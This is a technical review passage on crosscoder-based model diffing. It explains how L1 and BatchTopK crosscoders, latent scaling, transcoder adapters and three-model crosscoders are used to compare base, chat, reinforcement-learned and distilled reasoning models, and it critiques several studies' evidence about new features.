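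- The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$, is for latent decoupling. If other latents rebuild the feature in the base model, it appears in the base model's reconstruction.

A latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. It has to pass both tests because the error ratio misses fully decoupled features, which don't appear in the base model's error, and the reconstruction ratio misses fully shrunken ones, which don't appear in the base model's reconstruction.

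A latent can pass these thresholds even if the base model has a weak form of the feature it represents. In the shrinkage example above, the feature with a base contribution of 0.15 has an error ratio of 0.15 and passes, while the one with a base contribution of 0.25 fails.

### How many of the differences were real

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, which suggests decoupling, and some had error ratios of up to about 0.5, which suggests shrinkage. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents had error ratios close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents.

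A crosscoder can produce few false exclusives simply because it labels few latents as exclusive, so Minder and colleagues also compared equal numbers of latents. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms, most of which fall short of the 0.9 cut-off, and compared them with the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every threshold they chose for the two ratios. At a threshold of 0.2, 301 BatchTopK latents and 13 L1 latents passed, and at 0.4, 979 and 201 did.

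Under BatchTopK, the relative decoder norm also indicates fairly well how specific a latent is, with a correlation of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. In the L1 crosscoder, it did little to identify the latents with the lowest error ratios. Firing frequency was more informative there, because latents that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios (a rank correlation of 0.83). The dense exclusive latents that puzzled Anthropic's researchers may therefore be partly a product of shrinkage. Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, because exclusive latents also fired more often than shared ones under BatchTopK, where the error ratios were close to zero.

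The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were mostly easy to interpret. One fires on personal questions, and much more strongly on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?" Others fire when the user says something false, asks for a summary or wants information that the model can't have, such as today's gold price. Several relate to refusals and have different triggers. The researchers added the direction for harmful requests to the chat model's activations on a question about making cheese. The model first said that it could not give instructions, then gave some general information.

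In the L1 crosscoder, the latents least affected by shrinkage and decoupling were about as interpretable as those in the BatchTopK crosscoder, while the most affected were clearly less interpretable. An existing L1 crosscoder may therefore still be useful if an auditor filters its exclusive latents with latent scaling.

### The same test on other models

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. Two pairs are base and chat versions of Meta's Llama models. The third compares the Gemma chat model with Meditron, a version of it trained further on medical text. The fourth compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a distilled student, with a Nemotron reasoning model that Nvidia produced by training the student further with reinforcement learning. The table counts latents exclusive to the tuned model. A latent is classed as false if latent scaling gives a ratio above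 0.6.

| Tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Meditron (from Gemma 2 2B chat) | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | – |
| Nemotron (from a DeepSeek student) | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | – |

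The L1 crosscoder did worst where training had changed the model least. This makes sense, because a loss that produces some false exclusives in any pair of models will produce mostly false ones when there are few real differences. The Nemotron row is the most relevant to distillation. Someone who relied on the L1 crosscoder would report that reinforcement learning had given the student 59 new features, when the student already had at least 58 of them.

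The BatchTopK crosscoder found no exclusive latents in either the Meditron or the Nemotron comparison. That avoids false alarms, but it doesn't show that the method would have found a new feature if one existed. Only two latents in the Nemotron comparison had ratios below 0.4, so either the extra training mostly changed how the student uses existing features or the crosscoder missed new ones.

Minder and colleagues also tested an open-source crosscoder for the same two Gemma models, which Kissane and colleagues had trained with an L1 penalty on 400 million tokens, half of them from chat transcripts. It reconstructs about 77% of the variance in the activations with an average of 81 active latents per token, and Kissane and colleagues considered it good enough for interpretability research.

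Minder and colleagues counted 265 chat-only latents in this dictionary. Of these, 17.7% had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents, and the error ratios were even higher than in their own L1 crosscoder. Other chat-only latents were clearly distinct from the shared ones. The same errors therefore appear in another team's dictionary, which has less than a quarter as many latents.

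The format of the training text may partly explain the difference in the number of chat-only latents. Kissane and colleagues used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead of Gemma's official chat template, whose special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends, because the template often broke the base model. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens, so a crosscoder trained without these tokens could miss many of the differences between the base and chat models.

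Other researchers have since followed the recommendation to use BatchTopK. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which introduces a crosscoder variant for models with narrow finetuning, cites shrinkage and decoupling as its reasons for avoiding an L1 penalty.

### Do the exclusive latents affect behaviour?

A latent could pass both ratio tests and still have no effect on what the chat model writes. Minder and colleagues therefore tested how far a set of latents *S* could turn the base model's activations into the chat model's. They ran both models on the same text, took the base model's activation at the middle layer and added what the latents in *S* contribute to the chat model:

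$$h_S(x)=h^{\text{base}}(x)+\sum_{j\in S}f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They then fed the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's original ones. With no latents added, the divergence measures how much is lost by using the base model's activations. Adding useful latents should reduce this divergence.

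The test used 512 conversations with answers from the chat model. The researchers measured the divergence over whole answers and separately over the second through tenth tokens, where it was more than three times as large. The start of an answer strongly influences the rest, for instance when the model refuses.

First they replaced the crosscoder's entire reconstruction of the base activation with its reconstruction of the chat activation. This reduced the divergence by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over the first nine tokens, with almost no difference between the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. The two dictionaries therefore hold about the same amount of information about the chat model's behaviour, but differ in how well their labels show where that information is.

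To test the labels, the researchers ranked each crosscoder's 3,176 latents by relative decoder norm and added either the top half or the bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the divergence on the first nine tokens by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. One would expect this if many of its latents are false, since adding a feature the base model already has can't bring it closer to the chat model and may overshoot. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the top half of the BatchTopK latents.

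The crosscoders also missed much of the difference between the models. When the researchers kept the reconstruction of the base activation and swapped in only the chat model's reconstruction error, the divergence over whole answers fell by slightly more than 59%. The part of the activation that the dictionary fails to capture therefore holds at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part it captures. The reductions from the error and the reconstruction add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of a whole. On the first nine tokens, swapping in the error reduced the divergence less than half as much as swapping in the reconstruction. An auditor with a perfectly accurate list of exclusive latents could still be unable to explain much of how the two models differ in long answers.

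A follow-up post from the same project, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), describes a simpler method that did better on this test. The researchers subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the KL divergence gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder's. The autoencoder's error closed only 30%. The post concludes that it is unclear whether crosscoders should be the default tool for comparing models.

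Subtracting activations can show how a student differs from its starting model, because the two have the same width and mostly the same directions. It doesn't work for a teacher and student of different widths. Even at equal width, the result means little if the two models were trained separately, since the same position in their activations may not represent the same thing. A crosscoder can still compare models in these cases.

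### What BatchTopK can miss

Minder et al. and Jiralerspong and Bricken both point out that BatchTopK still favors shared latents, a bias that Anthropic's researchers described. A shared latent can still displace an exclusive latent that matters a lot to one model, even if the shared latent helps each model less.

Minder and colleagues tried to remove this preference by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more latents passed the ratio tests. They concluded that the preference for shared latents helps prevent false exclusives. If so, a crosscoder that better avoids false differences may also be worse at finding small real ones.

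Some real differences may also be hidden among the shared latents. In the Gemma comparison, 90% of the L1 crosscoder's shared latents had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, but only 61% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's did. The researchers did not study the shared latents below that threshold. Some may represent one feature that points in different directions in the two models, and others may represent two different features that share a latent because they often occur together.

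The problem is worse for models with no common origin. When Chaudhari and colleagues trained a standard crosscoder on their dense and mixture-of-experts models, it classed many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors were almost at right angles. They concluded that the standard loss overestimates how much such models have in common. If a teacher were compared with a student trained from random weights, this error would make distillation look more successful than it was.

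### What this means for a distilled student

A small student often has less room for features than its teacher, so it may keep a weak copy of a feature that is strong in the teacher. An L1 crosscoder then falsely shows the feature as lost, because the student's short vector shrinks to zero while the teacher's vector remains, making the latent look exclusive to the teacher. Decoupling can add to these false losses if the student uses a feature in different contexts from the teacher.

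Shrinkage can make a feature look lost even if the student has copied the teacher's features in the right proportions. Suppose all of the student's activations are a third as large as the teacher's. With λ = 0.4, a feature that contributes 0.6 in the teacher and 0.2 in the student ends up with a vector of length 0.4 in the teacher and zero in the student. Rescaling both models' activations to the same average size before training would remove this cause of false losses, but features that really are weaker in the student would still shrink.

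Latent scaling is harder to use between a teacher and a student than between two versions of Gemma. It fits one model's decoder vector to the other model's activations, which is impossible if their widths differ. If the widths are equal but the models were trained separately, the student may represent the same feature in another direction. The ratio would then be close to zero, as if the student had lost the feature. The test is most reliable for comparing a student with its starting model.

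Minder and colleagues note that they studied only the middle layers of small models and don't know how their results depend on the size of the dictionary or the number of active latents. They also point out that latent scaling identifies chat-specific latents so well that it might work with other kinds of dictionaries, which could make the crosscoder unnecessary for this purpose.

Minder and colleagues studied mainly chat-only latents and left the base-only and shared ones largely unexplored. This is the most important limit for distillation, because base-only latents are the ones that would represent lost features when an auditor compares a student with its starting model. The L1 loss treats both models alike, so shrinkage and decoupling should create false base-only latents too. But Minder and colleagues did not measure how many of the L1 crosscoder's 1,437 base-only latents were false,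 and the BatchTopK crosscoder yielded only five to examine.

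## Qwen students trained on a stronger model's written reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with six smaller student models. It made them by finetuning open Qwen and Llama models for two or three epochs on 800,000 examples (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The students learned to imitate R1's written answers, which include long reasoning before the result.

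Baek and Tegmark compared three of these students, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, with the Qwen models they started from. For each pair, they trained a crosscoder with 32,768 latents on activations from halfway through both models. The training text was 400 million tokens, half of it R1's reasoning about mathematics, science and code, and half general text.

Most latents had a relative decoder norm near 0.5, and their number fell exponentially toward both ends of the scale. Baek and Tegmark graphed this distribution but did not set a cut-off or count the exclusive latents. They ranked the latents by relative decoder norm and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to describe the 100 at each end.

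The 100 latents at the student's end included several for reasoning. One, which Baek and Tegmark call self-reflection, fired where the text reconsiders an earlier step, often with the word "Wait". Another fired where the student verifies a result, for example by working through a test case by hand.

### Are the reasoning latents new?

Baek and Tegmark trained their crosscoders with an L1 loss and report no test for false exclusives. Their paper came out shortly before Minder and colleagues described complete shrinkage and introduced latent scaling. In Minder and colleagues' comparisons, between half and nearly all of the L1 crosscoders' exclusive latents were false, so a high relative decoder norm is weak evidence that a reasoning latent is new.

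Some of the 100 latents at the starting model's end also fired on reasoning text. This is a warning sign, because decoupling would produce the same pattern, with one latent for each model. Baek and Tegmark instead favor the explanation that the starting model's latents represent only the word "wait", while the student's represent self-reflection. Steering the starting model with those latents did not make it correct itself more, and ablating reasoning latents hardly affected it. The starting model also seldom corrects itself and gives words like "wait" much lower scores than the student does.

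This is decent evidence that the starting model doesn't use the feature to correct itself, but it could still have the feature. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for it in the starting model for DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student. They ran R1's reasoning through this starting model and recorded its activations in a five-token window that begins 12 tokens before each backtracking sentence. They used these activations to compute a direction for backtracking, then steered the student with it. They think reasoning training repurposes something the starting model already represents.

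In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained an L1 crosscoder on the same Llama pair. They estimated how much each of its 32,768 latents raises or lowers the probability of "wait" just before the student writes it, then examined the 50 that raise it most and the 50 that lower it most. Both groups included many latents shared with the starting model. The researchers were surprised to find more student-only latents in the group that lowers the probability. They ask readers to take the sorting into shared and student-only latents "with a grain of salt" because of errors that Minder and colleagues had found.

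So a student's hesitation probably depends on many features it had before distillation. Other features involved may be new, but neither Llama experiment shows how many.

### What ablation and steering add

For their ablation test, Baek and Tegmark chose words that mark four kinds of reasoning: "Wait" for self-reflection, "Therefore" and "Thus" for deduction, "Alternatively" for trying another approach, and "But" and "However" for contrast. They zeroed latents that often fire on these words and have a relative decoder norm above 0.5, then measured the change in the words' raw scores, averaged over 100 random occurrences. The student's scores dropped considerably for all four kinds of reasoning, while the starting model's scores barely changed.

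The way they selected the latents favours this result. Setting latent *j* to zero subtracts $f_j(x)\,d_j^m$ from the activation of model *m*. A relative decoder norm above 0.5 means that the student's decoder vector is longer than the starting model's, and at 0.8 the test subtracts a vector four times as long from the student. This would disturb the student more even if both models used the direction in the same way.

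The bias is small for latents just above 0.5, and most of the dictionary lies near 0.5, so the bias may not explain the whole difference. Baek and Tegmark don't report a fairer test that subtracts vectors of equal length from both models. They also don't report ablating latents that score below 0.5, which would show whether this degrades the starting model more.

The steering results are more direct evidence that the latents matter in the student, although Baek and Tegmark show only single prompts. Adding one latent's direction made the student deliberate at length over "What is 5-1?" and repeatedly check its answer. Another latent had the opposite effect. When asked to continue the sequence 16, 32, 48, the student tried several patterns without steering but went almost straight to 64 with it.

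Troitskii and colleagues measured such effects on 100 competition mathematics problems, steering the first 100 tokens of each answer with one latent at a time. All four latents they tried made the answers longer, by a median of 21% to 45%. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original 81% for three of the latents and fell to 61% for the fourth. Both sets of results show that a latent can influence how long a student reasons, but not whether the latent is new, since a direction the starting model already had could steer the student just as well.

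### Do larger students gain more features?

The average relative decoder norm was clearly higher in the 14-billion-parameter pair than in the two smaller pairs. Baek and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger students may develop more features of their own.

However, DeepSeek started the 1.5B and 7B students from Qwen2.5-Math, which was already specialised in mathematics, and the 14B student from the general Qwen2.5-14B. R1's mathematical reasoning may have been newer to the general model. Separating this explanation from the effect of size would require distilling R1 into models of different sizes from the same family.

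The average is also a poor guide to the number of exclusive latents. If 2% of the latents were exclusive to the student and the rest were shared equally, the average would be 0.51. If no latents were exclusive but the student's activations were all 10% larger, every latent would score 1.1/2.1, so the average would be 0.52. Baek and Tegmark don't mention rescaling the activations to rule this out.

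Baek and Tegmark also found a change in geometry that depends on model size. In many language models, the direction from "man" to "woman" is similar to the direction from "king" to "queen", so the four words form a rough parallelogram. They measured how close such word pairs come to a true parallelogram. The 1.5B student's pairs were generally further from one than its starting model's, while the 14B student's were closer for every kind of relation they tried. This comparison has the same weakness, because the 14B student is again the only one that started from a general model.

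### Imitation and reinforcement learning from the same start

Shi and colleagues trained their own models to control the starting point. They trained a student and a reinforcement-learned model from each of two starting models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The student imitated complete solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with the incorrect ones removed. The reinforcement-learned model wrote its own solutions and was rewarded only for correct final answers.

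The table gives their accuracy, in per cent, on one mathematics test and two tests of general knowledge.

| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| – student | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| – reinforcement-learned | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| – student | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| – reinforcement-learned | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

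Both students improved greatly at mathematics, but the 7B student lost more than half of its accuracy on CommonsenseQA. The models trained with reinforcement learning improved at mathematics with little or no loss on other tasks.

Shi and colleagues then trained a crosscoder on each tuned model paired with its starting model. They used the same mixture of text as Baek and Tegmark, and also an L1 loss. Most latents again scored near 0.5. In the students' crosscoders, many latents scored above 0.8, some close to 1, and a smaller but noticeable group scored close to 0. The reinforcement-learned models had very few latents at either end. The researchers found the same contrast when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

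These results also appear only as graphs, without counts, and 0.8 is a generous threshold. It equals 0.875 in Minder and colleagues' formula, just below their cut-off for an exclusive latent.

The reinforcement-learned model is a useful control that Baek and Tegmark lacked. Both comparisons use the same starting model, text and loss, so the L1 penalty can create false exclusives in both. If it created equally many in each, the extra exclusives in the student's comparison would be real differences.

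The number of false exclusives seems to grow with the amount of change, since Minder and colleagues found far more after chat training than after extra reinforcement learning on a DeepSeek student. The longer tails are good evidence that imitation changed the activations more than reinforcement learning did, but they don't show how many new features the student has. Latent scaling would help here, but Shi and colleagues don't report using it.

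They attribute the contrast to the kind of supervision. Imitation prescribes every token of the reasoning, while reinforcement learning lets the model reach the answer in its own way. But the learning rate was also 50 times higher for imitation (5 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 10⁻⁶), and a lower rate might have produced shorter tails.

Shi and colleagues interpret the latents near 0 as features that the student suppressed or abandoned. They did not test whether these latents are connected to the lost accuracy on general knowledge. They could have ablated them in the starting model to see whether it began to fail the same questions as the student.

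They also suggest that larger models gain more distinctive features, because the Qwen2.5-7B crosscoders had more extreme scores than the Qwen3-4B ones. But the two starting models also belong to different generations of Qwen, so this comparison, like Baek and Tegmark's, doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### When the student's latents appear

Shi and colleagues saved each model at every 20% of its single training epoch, trained a crosscoder on each checkpoint, and listed the 50 latents with the highest relative decoder norms in each crosscoder. The student's lists shared many latents from early on, while the reinforcement-learned model's lists changed almost completely between checkpoints until near the end. They conclude that imitation quickly introduces a set of features and then mostly adjusts their strength, while reinforcement learning keeps reorganising the features.

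The conclusion about reinforcement learning is shaky, because Shi and colleagues don't explain how they matched latents between the separately trained crosscoders. The reinforcement-learned model also had very few latents with extreme scores, so small random variations between crosscoders could change which ones made the top 50 even if the model hardly changed. The conclusion about the student is more believable, because such variations would tend to reduce the overlap rather than create it.

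Training a single crosscoder on the starting model, the student and the reinforcement-learned model avoids the matching problem. Shi and colleagues trained one for each Qwen family and computed each model's share of every latent's total decoder norm. Many latents belonged largely to the student and far fewer to the reinforcement-learned model, consistent with the pairwise results. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly reweights features that all three models share. Yu and colleagues also describe a reweighting of shared features in a student trained by on-policy distillation.

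### Interventions on the reinforcement-learned model

Shi and colleagues' interventions concern reinforcement learning, not imitation. They wanted to know why training on mathematics alone had improved the model's answers about science and common sense. They collected the questions from five general-knowledge tests that the starting model got wrong and the reinforcement-learned model got right. They then looked for latents that were more active in the reinforcement-learned model at the last token of these questions, and kept those that stood out on all five tests. This left 50 latents for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

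Setting these latents to zero in the reinforcement-learned models made them fail 14–46% of the questions, depending on the model and test. Fixing the latents at a high value in the starting models made those models answer 12.5–56% correctly. Both effects also appeared on two tests not used in the selection, with losses of 12–25% and gains of 23–33%.

The questions were chosen so that the reinforcement-learned model starts with all of them right and the starting model with all of them wrong, which guarantees that any change in either score will be in the expected direction. OpenBookQA, one of the five tests, offers four options per question, so an intervention that only made the starting model choose at random would raise its score there from 0 to about 25%. The reported gains are 36% and 12.5%. On PIQA, one of the two additional tests, there are only two options, and random guessing would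 beat both reported gains. Shi and colleagues report no control in which they change the same number of randomly chosen latents, which would have shown how much of the effect is specific to the selected ones.

If the effect is real, training reweighted features that the starting model already had. The researchers did not intervene on the latents that looked exclusive to the student, so there is no causal evidence for those.

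### Transcoder adapters

Sorting latents by decoder length has caused many of the problems so far. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) avoid this sorting in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* by modelling the change between two models directly. They applied their method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its R1-distilled version, a pair that Baek and Tegmark also compared.

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. A transcoder adapter *T* predicts only what distillation changed:

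$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{start}}(x)+T(x)\approx\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{student}}(x)$$

$$T(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}})+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *x* is the input to the MLP. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when one latent fires, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction the latent adds to the output. If distillation had not changed an MLP, its adapter would not need to add anything to the output.

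The researchers gave each of the 28 layers an adapter with 8,192 latents, or about 229,000 in total. They combined the student's attention layers, the starting model's MLPs and the adapters into a replacement for the student, and trained only the adapters. The loss trains the replacement to match the student's next-token probabilities and its activations at every layer, while an L1 penalty keeps the latents sparse. For another part of the loss, they pass activations from one model into the later layers of the other, which encourages each adapter to imitate its own layer instead of compensating for errors elsewhere.

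To measure faithfulness, the researchers counted how often each model's most likely next token differed from the student's.

| Model | Different from the student |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.2% |
| Student with the starting model's MLPs, no adapters | 28.5% |
| Same, with the sparsest adapters (0.1 active latents per layer and token) | 13.6% |
| Same, with the densest adapters (10 active latents) | 9.2% |
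| Same, with the MLPs finetuned instead of adapters | 8.5% |

The second row tests whether changes to attention alone produced the student's reasoning. Adapters would have missed this because they can't represent those changes. The model with the student's attention and the starting model's MLPs wrote short answers and showed little sign of reasoning.

With adapters, the replacement wrote answers about as long as the student's, from around 4,000 tokens on MATH500 to 13,000 on AIME25, a harder mathematics test. It typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy the student gained through distillation, but it was less stable. With the adapters Hu and colleagues studied most closely, which have 1.4 active latents per layer and token, 8.3% of its answers broke down into repetition, compared with 0.2% of the student's.

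### How much of the change concerned reasoning?

Hu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify 7,000 of the latents by the passages that activate them and the tokens they promote. About 48% seemed to concern general language, such as punctuation, and 37% technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6% related to the distinctive habits of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt or rechecking a result. The researchers suggest that distillation may have worked more by increasing the student's knowledge of technical subjects than by adding mechanisms for reasoning.

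That may be reading too much into the counts. The passages came from reasoning transcripts that are 71% mathematics, 21% code and 8% science, so technical content would activate many latents regardless of their function. Hu and colleagues also caution that these passages show which inputs trigger new computation, not whether the student represents anything new. Their study of the word "wait" shows that a small group of latents can have a large effect.

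In one example, the replacement model had worked on a competition problem for about 1,100 tokens and reached the correct answer, 70, but its most likely next token was "Wait". The researchers traced this prediction mostly to latents that directly promote words of hesitation. These latents depended partly on others that fire on the formatting of the prompt. The answer itself made no meaningful contribution, and the researchers found no latents for checking the answer or representing uncertainty about it.

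A label like "self-reflection" could be misleading, because a latent that fires at "Wait" may only make the student write the word, without detecting any mistake.

To test the explanation, Hu and colleagues picked out 4,812 latents that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that fire at fixed positions in the prompt, together about 2.5% of all latents. Removing both groups cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and shortened the average answer from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy held up on three of four benchmarks but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME25.

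The reverse test started from the model without adapters, which almost never wrote "wait". Adding the prompt latents alone raised the word's frequency to 0.2 per thousand tokens and adding the hesitation latents alone raised it to 1.5, but adding both raised it to 8.2. Adding or removing even 50,000 random latents had less effect than doing the same with the 5,623 selected ones. Suppressing the selected latents in the real student also shortened its answers and slightly reduced its accuracy.

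This is the strongest causal evidence about any of these students, because it covers whole answers and includes a random control, but it doesn't list the features gained and lost. The hesitation latents seemed to rely mainly on what the starting model already represented, which fits Ward and colleagues' result for the Llama student. A lost feature would be harder to spot, since it could appear as a latent that cancels part of what the starting model's MLP computes. Hu and colleagues did not sort their latents by whether they do this.

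They also trained adapters for a 32-billion-parameter pair and found them similarly faithful. Qwen trained the tuned model in that pair, QwQ-32B, with reinforcement learning rather than distillation, so only the 7B results are evidence about distillation. The model card for Qwen's *QwQ-32B* (2025) gives the release's title as "Embracing the Power of Reinforcement Learning".

### The missing teacher

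Baek and Tegmark, Shi and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues all compared a student with its starting model. None examined the teacher's activations, so they can't show that a new feature came from the teacher. Hu and colleagues trained their adapters on transcripts from QwQ-32B instead of transcripts from the teacher, R1.

A student could develop features for self-reflection without copying them from its teacher. DeepSeek trained an earlier model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without giving it written reasoning to imitate. During training, its use of ten reflective words, including "wait", "verify" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after about 8,000 training steps.

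The students' written reasoning shows some evidence of transfer. *ReJump* (2025) represents a model's reasoning as a tree of steps and records the order in which the model jumps between them. In most of its comparisons, the students' reasoning was closer in structure to the teacher's than to the starting model's. But students can adopt a teacher's way of working through a problem while relying on different features, so this similarity doesn't establish what changed inside them.

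Shi and colleagues could have checked which of the student's new latents the teacher shares by adding the teacher to their three-model crosscoder. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, is openly available and about the same size as the model for which Hu and colleagues trained their largest adapters. The reinforcement-learned model, which was trained on the same problems without the teacher's solutions, would have helped to show which of those latents arise without them.

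## On-policy distillation seen through a three-model crosscoder

In a September 2026 study, Yu and colleagues trained each crosscoder on the starting model, the student and the teacher together. They conclude that on-policy distillation gives the student no new features and only changes how it uses the ones it already shares with the teacher.

### One starting model, three teachers

The main experiments all start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of the students that DeepSeek trained on R1's written reasoning. Yu and colleagues distilled it separately from three teachers:

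- **JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B** is the starting model itself after further reinforcement learning.
- **R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** is a larger R1 student from the same DeepSeek release.
- **Skywork-OR1-Math-7B** is that larger R1 student after further reinforcement learning.

Each student made one pass through about 17,000 mathematics problems and wrote four answers to each. At every token, training used the reverse KL divergence to compare the student's and teacher's probabilities for the student's 16 most likely tokens. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, on which the starting model averaged 41.6%.

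| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL 1.5B | 60.5% | 56.6% | 80% |
| Skywork 7B | 71.1% | 49.4% | 26% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 9% |

The R1-Distill teacher is slightly better than JustRL but taught the student almost nothing. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reported the same failure earlier and offers an explanation. In one experiment, distilling JustRL from its starting model undid the gains from reinforcement learning. Distilling it from R1-Distill 7B instead lowered it to about the same level, even though this teacher scored higher than JustRL. On text that a 1.5B student writes, the two R1-distilled models seem to make nearly the same predictions, so the smaller one can learn little from the larger.

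### What three decoder vectors can show

Each latent now has three decoder vectors, one per model. Yu and colleagues compute each model's share of the vectors' total length, corrected for width. An ideal crosscoder would give the following shares.

| What happened to the feature | Starting model | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| acquired from the teacher | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| inherited from the starting model | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
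| kept, and the teacher has it too | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| invented by the student | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dropped, as the teacher lacks it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dropped, although the teacher has it | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| never acquired | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row is different, so a single dictionary can separate all seven cases.

Yu and colleagues say a model dominates a latent if its share is above one half. This criterion would detect a feature that the student developed on its own but not one that it acquired from the teacher, because the student and the teacher would each have half. An acquired feature would show up as a latent whose share is much larger for the student than for the starting model.

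### The swap readout

All three models share each latent's activation, so the researchers read the student alone with a method they call the swap readout.

Let B stand for the starting model. On a given token, latent *j* gets the score

$$a_j=e_j^B\cdot h^B+e_j^S\cdot h^S+e_j^T\cdot h^T+b_j$$

and fires if the score exceeds a threshold. The obvious way to read the student would be to keep its own term and leave the starting model's slot empty. This doesn't work, because the two models are so similar that training never settles how to divide the work between their encoders. The activations of the starting model and the student differ by only 7–12% of their length. The effect of this becomes clear if the two terms are rewritten as

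$$e_j^B\cdot h^B+e_j^S\cdot h^S=(e_j^B+e_j^S)\cdot\frac{h^B+h^S}{2}+\frac{e_j^B-e_j^S}{2}\cdot(h^B-h^S)$$

The sum of the encoder vectors multiplies the average activation, which is large, while their difference multiplies the difference between the activations, which is small. Training adjusts each quantity in proportion to what it multiplies, so it sets the sum but barely moves the difference from its random initial value. In Yu and colleagues' crosscoders, half the difference was about 0.5 times the size of the sum before training and 0.52–0.61 times afterward.

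Suppose activations are single numbers, 5 in the starting model and 5.5 in the student. One training run produces encoder weights of 0.9 for the starting model and 0.3 for the student, and another produces 0.4 and 0.8. Multiplying each model's activation by the weight in its own slot gives 4.5 and 1.65 in the first run, as if distillation had cut the latent's activation by more than half. In the second run it gives 2.0 and 4.4, as if distillation had more than doubled it. The weights add up to 1.2 in both runs, and multiplying each activation by that sum gives 1.2 × 5 = 6.0 and 1.2 × 5.5 = 6.6, the real increase of 10%.

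The swap readout uses only this sum. It puts the activation *h* of one version of the student into both slots and leaves the teacher's activation in place:

$$a_j(h)=(e_j^B+e_j^S)\cdot h+e_j^T\cdot h^T+b_j$$

If *h* and *h′* come from two versions of the student on the same token, the latent's score changes by $(e_j^B+e_j^S)\cdot(h'-h)$. The teacher's term cancels, so any change comes from the student. The method first rescales each version's activations to the same average length, because a version with larger activations would otherwise push more latents over the threshold. It also works on versions the crosscoder was not trained on. The choice of readout matters, because reading the student through its own slot gives active latents that overlap with the swap readout's by only about 30%.

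The teacher's term cancels from the change in score but still counts toward each score, which could hide a feature the student acquired. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the teacher's activation contributes 3. If the student contributes 0 before distillation and 3 after it, the scores are 3 and 6, and the latent fires both times. The student has gained the feature, but the readout shows only a stronger activation. Detecting the gain would then require the decoder shares.

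### Almost nothing gained, lost or moved

In all three settings, the student dominated no latent, and its decoder shares had the same distribution as the starting model's. The swap readout also showed no latent that the student had gained or lost. Between 15,000 and 16,000 latents in each dictionary fired at least 100 times across the two versions combined. Of these, 98.2% changed their firing rate by less than 20% with the JustRL teacher, 99.6% with Skywork and 99.4% with R1-Distill. Roughly 270, 60 and 90 latents, respectively, had larger changes.

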